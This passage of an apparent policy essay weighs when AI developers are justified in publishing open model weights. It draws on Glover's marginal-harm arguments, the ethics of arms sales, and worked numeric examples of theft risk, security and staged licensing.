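Glover's best-known example deals with harms too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but everyone still goes hungry. He concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of the total. The same reasoning applies to a series of model releases that each make hacking slightly cheaper.

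He treats sharp thresholds differently. An extra vote for a candidate who is already winning easily doesn't change who wins. If an open model already gives amateurs all the help they need to make a known weapon, a second model with the same ability adds little to that danger. "It makes no difference" is then a sound argument, provided the first model is good enough and easy to get.

Governments use the excuse to defend arms sales. In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Christensen cites the former British foreign secretary Philip Hammond among those who have argued that a regime would otherwise buy its weapons elsewhere. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), Christensen replies that such sales often leave the regime's victims worse off than they would have been without the sale. The excuse is harder to use for open weights. An arms dealer can claim to know that a particular buyer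 had another supplier, but a developer that publishes weights would have to claim to know that everyone had another source.

Some people reject the excuse even when it is true, because they think it matters who does the harm. Glover discusses this view through Solzhenitsyn's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. A developer who agreed might refuse to publish the single-rival model regardless of the formula's result. Glover was unsympathetic, since one person's refusal to take part in a harm may leave others worse off. For a closed model, those others would include the researchers and small companies that could have used the weights.

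### When the impossibility argument nearly succeeds

The argument for release is strongest when one state accounts for almost all of a model's danger and is nearly certain to steal the model soon. Publishing the single-rival model on the day of the theft adds 8.8 units of harm. If release would benefit universities, small companies and allies by more than that, and they could not get the same benefit another way, the developer should publish.

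A developer should first check whether better security would change the figures. If it could lower the chance of theft from 95% to 60% at an acceptable cost, release would add 42.4 units of harm instead of 8.8. A small, poor developer may be unable to do this, but a rich one with several years to prepare might manage it. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore be right to make different choices.

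They should also consider options between closure and full release. NTIA mentions giving weights only to vetted researchers, and releasing parts of a system in stages to allow time to study the risks. Suppose public release of the single-rival model would bring benefits worth 15 units, for a net gain of 6.2. Licensing the weights to selected universities and companies would help fewer people, but if it brought benefits worth 10 units and added only 1 unit of harm, its net gain of 9 would make it the better choice.

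### When a well-guarded model is still worth releasing

Supporters of the cost-raising argument can show that security lowers the chance of theft, but that is not enough to justify keeping a model closed. Even with perfect security, closure can prevent at most A, the harm that release would add. If the benefits of release would be greater than A, the developer should release the weights, however well it could guard them.

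Suppose a small model translates between regional languages. If everyone had it, it would cause 2 units of harm, mostly through slightly better scams, and 10 units of benefit, because local groups could adapt it and run it offline. A company that kept its weights at SL5 would prevent at most 2 units of harm and give up 10 units of benefit, and it would also have to pay for the security.

Kapoor and colleagues say their method is not a complete guide to release, because it does not weigh the benefits against the risks or count what people lose when a developer keeps a model closed. It also can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. Such dangers are a reason for caution with a model that can do something new, but a weak reason to withhold one that does the same things as open models people have used for years.

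A developer may still keep a low-risk model closed for commercial reasons, but it should not present them as a matter of national security.
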